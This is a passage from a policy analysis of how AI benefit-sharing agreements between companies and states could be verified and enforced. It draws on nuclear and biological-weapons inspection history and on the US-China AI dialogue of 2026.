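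A state may be less willing to help the beneficiary if it already knows about the windfall. If Larkfield hides $200 billion of income from everyone, the US Treasury loses $42 billion in corporate tax at the 21% rate, so the government has a reason to help find it. If the government knows about the income and taxes it in secret, it may gain from the breach, because a $20 billion payment that Larkfield could deduct from its taxable profit would cost the Treasury $4.2 billion. The government may also dislike seeing the rest of the payment go to a foreign or global fund.

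Drafters can prepare for some of this. The agreement should count government payments as profit, including compensation for a model the state takes over. It could also release the shares in escrow if secrecy rules keep the verifier out for more than 90 days. The government could still block the release, but it would have to do so openly.

### Good reasons for secrecy

A government may classify a model to keep others from stealing it. In the spring of 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model from the public so that hackers couldn't exploit it. Theft can also hurt the beneficiary, because a rival that copies Larkfield's model can take its customers and owes nothing under the agreement.

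But a government can protect a model without hiding how much money the model earns. Since 2007, the United States has published the total budget of its main intelligence programme each year while keeping nearly all the details secret. It could publish the total income from classified AI work in the same way. An auditor with a security clearance, perhaps from the legislature's audit office, could check the figure.

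The beneficiary would then rely on one part of a government to expose another. An American charity might accept that, but a rival country probably would not.

### Promises to share between countries

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how a leading country or its companies could share resources for building AI (such as chips and data), access to finished systems, or part of the proceeds.

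Some supporters of sharing AI's benefits between countries want to reduce poverty or make poorer countries less dependent on foreign technology. A leading country may also have strategic reasons to share. Promising other countries a share gives them less reason to race, as a windfall pledge does between companies. The leader could also require them to follow safety rules in return, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme offered civilian nuclear technology.

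Sharing AI technology affects the race differently from sharing money. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing the technology could bring a lagging country close enough to compete when it would otherwise have stayed out. Money is less directly useful for catching up, though a country can spend it on chips.

Several bodies could distribute the money. A leading country could tax its AI companies and increase its foreign aid, or several countries could create a fund that buys shares in those companies and pays the dividends abroad. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes development funds through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. The draft agreement *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) only asks states to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits, so a state could share almost nothing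 without clearly breaking the agreement.

Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) exceeded this target in 2023. Governments publish these figures, so everyone can see who falls short, but the target isn't legally binding and nobody can collect the difference.

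A broken promise could leave the recipient worse off than no promise would. If a country closes its own AI programme in return for access to a foreign model, it may need years to rebuild the programme after access ends.

Each side would have to check different things:

| What the countries share | What the recipient must verify | What the provider must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Money | How much the provider earns from AI, including secret and state-owned projects | That the recipient spends the money as agreed and keeps any promise to limit its own AI work |
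| Access to a model | That users get the promised model at the promised speed, and that the provider has no better one if it promised its best | That users don't misuse the model or copy its abilities into their own |
| Chips, data or training | That the chips arrive, work and can't be switched off from abroad | That the recipient doesn't resell the chips or use them for forbidden training |

The financial gain from AI is especially hard to verify when the developer is a state. An army that uses AI to plan its operations records no profit, and neither does a ministry that replaces half its staff. The parties to the agreement could instead base the payment on the state's national income, though that includes much more than AI. The state calculates that figure itself, but other countries have their own customs records of what they buy from it. An unexplained rise in its exports would be a reason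 to ask the state for an explanation.

### What carries over from treaties that limit training

Most verification schemes for AI are meant to detect forbidden training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, examines how governments could be sure that nobody is secretly training a frontier model. Under a sharing agreement, training may be legal, and the inspector has to find out how much a country gained and whether it paid.

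Scher and Thiergart explicitly exclude benefit sharing from their study. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, but only two include financial intelligence, which a sharing agreement needs most.

Chip registers and inspections work well when countries share computing capacity, because the provider can check where the chips are. They help less when countries share money, because chip records don't show profit. Methods that distinguish training from inference are even less useful, since a sharing agreement allows both.

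If an agreement promises access to a model, tests of the model's identity are valuable. Scher and Thiergart describe running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. If the same model file runs there during the tests and in daily use, the recipient knows it is getting the model it tested. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The method also can't reveal a better model that the provider keeps elsewhere.

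Interviews and whistleblower programmes apply to both kinds of agreement, but the verifier would have to question treasury officials as well as engineers. A state can also punish informants far more severely than a company can.

### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre and reported no diversion. But during the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

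After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 forced it to accept much wider inspections. In June, inspectors photographed trucks leaving a military site with magnetic equipment for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted in July that it had worked on several enrichment methods, and in September the inspectors found documents on the design of a nuclear weapon.

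The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a set of extra inspection powers that each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts them must also declare its uranium mines, related research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there. They can also take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

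Routine inspections before 1991 missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme because they covered only what Iraq had declared. Even a perfect register of declared chips could miss secret AI development in the same way. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the war with the help of a defector, satellite images and rights of access that Iraq accepted only because it had lost. The broader inspection powers introduced in 1997 depend on a state's consent, and Iran stopped applying them in 2021 during a dispute over sanctions.

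Iraq also shows the risk of sharing resources. France and the Soviet Union had supplied it with reactors and fuel for peaceful research. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from that fuel, although the IAEA had been monitoring the fuel.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material in some ways. Uranium particles can remain in a building for years, but a developer can copy a model elsewhere and erase the original. The IAEA also treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors have no similar quantity for judging whether a country has received an AI windfall.

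The political comparison is even weaker. The NPT requires full inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the other three recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agreement would need thorough inspections in the countries leading in AI, because they would owe the money.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

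The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing or keeping biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that also made vaccines and medicines.

In April 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Ten years later, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, where he had run an institute. President Boris Yeltsin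 acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

A state can evidently keep a secret that involves many people. Suppose 1,000 people knew the purpose of Biopreparat, and each had even a 0.01% chance a month of telling a foreign government, independently of the others. The chance of at least one detailed account within 15 years would have been over 99.9%. Since none came, either the individual chance was much lower or the people didn't decide independently, and a police state can cause both.

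Without declarations or inspections, other countries had nothing to check their clues against. In Iraq, a building missing from the official list became evidence once inspectors learned what it contained. A Soviet vaccine institute, however, was legal and had a lawful purpose. A commercial AI developer could provide similar cover for a state project.

The convention also gave other countries no good way to act on their suspicions. They could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Negotiators later worked for years on an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose defence and commercial secrets.

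An AI windfall may be harder to hide than a stock of anthrax, because a country has to spend the money or sell something to benefit. Enforcers lose that advantage if the state uses its AI mainly to strengthen its armed forces. Insiders may also feel less need to speak out, since keeping money at home troubles fewer people than making biological weapons.

### What other states can do about a breach

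The verification literature often stops at detection. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement aside, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse the institutions that would punish a violation. But detection didn't stop North Korea from getting a nuclear bomb. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that its plutonium samples didn't match its declaration. North Korea refused them access to two suspicious sites in 1993, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

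Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. That presumption solves the problem of proof but doesn't produce any money.

If nobody can collect the debt from a state, deterrence depends on S, the total cost that other countries impose after they detect a breach. Hiding is unprofitable only if S is at least D/q, where D is the debt and q is the chance of detection. For a debt of $100 billion and a 50% chance of detection, S must be at least $200 billion. The state must also believe that other countries will impose this cost, even though most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them.

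One possible response is to withhold chips and cloud access. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access may require a foreign data centre to get American permission even for chips it already owns if it starts using them to serve large Chinese customers, according to National Law Review. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or put companies on a trade blacklist.

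But the United States is one of the countries most likely to owe a share, and most recipients have no chips to withhold from it. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some power through ASML and TSMC, and China has some through critical minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and that its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. A group of poor countries would therefore be more likely to receive its share if an important supplier belonged to the same agreement.

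If a recipient secretly trains a forbidden model, the provider can suspend its payments or access. But Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider can use the same power to coerce recipients into unrelated favours. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A benefit-sharing agreement could apply this by requiring a panel of countries to confirm the breach before the provider stops a payment.

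Trade sanctions would reach both sides. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for an international organisation that certifies whether countries meet AI standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Certification could also depend on paying the agreed share. Exclusion would be a serious threat to a country that sells AI services worldwide if enough large markets joined.

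Governments can also freeze assets, as Western governments did in 2022 with roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A state planning a breach would probably move its money home first, so the safest protection is an advance payment to a fund in a third country.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a system in which countries deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Sabotage over an unpaid debt would be reckless, but the paper's proposals against secrecy are also useful for sharing agreements. They include early tracking of all AI chips and a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines.

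Any of these responses requires evidence that other countries will believe. Baker and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to check the findings of intelligence agencies. A government may even keep quiet about a breach to protect the spy who discovered it.

### The US-China dialogue in late 2026

By late November 2026, the United States and China were talking about AI risks but had announced no agreement on sharing benefits or inspecting each other's projects. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue. After their September summit in Washington, China's Foreign Ministry said the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*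 (2026), the White House announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each country would have to reveal.

The planned US-China AI incident channel depends on each government knowing what its own companies have done and being willing to report it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still expects talks to help each government understand the risks.

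On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the US and China had established an AI dialogue. He expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Their disputes over AI chips remained unresolved, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

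An international inspectorate looks unlikely while Trump is president. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he rejected any global regulation that would control or restrain AI. An exchange of testing methods might still be possible, because each country could test its own models without revealing them. If the two governments later wanted to trade access to a model, they would at least have some tests that both understood.
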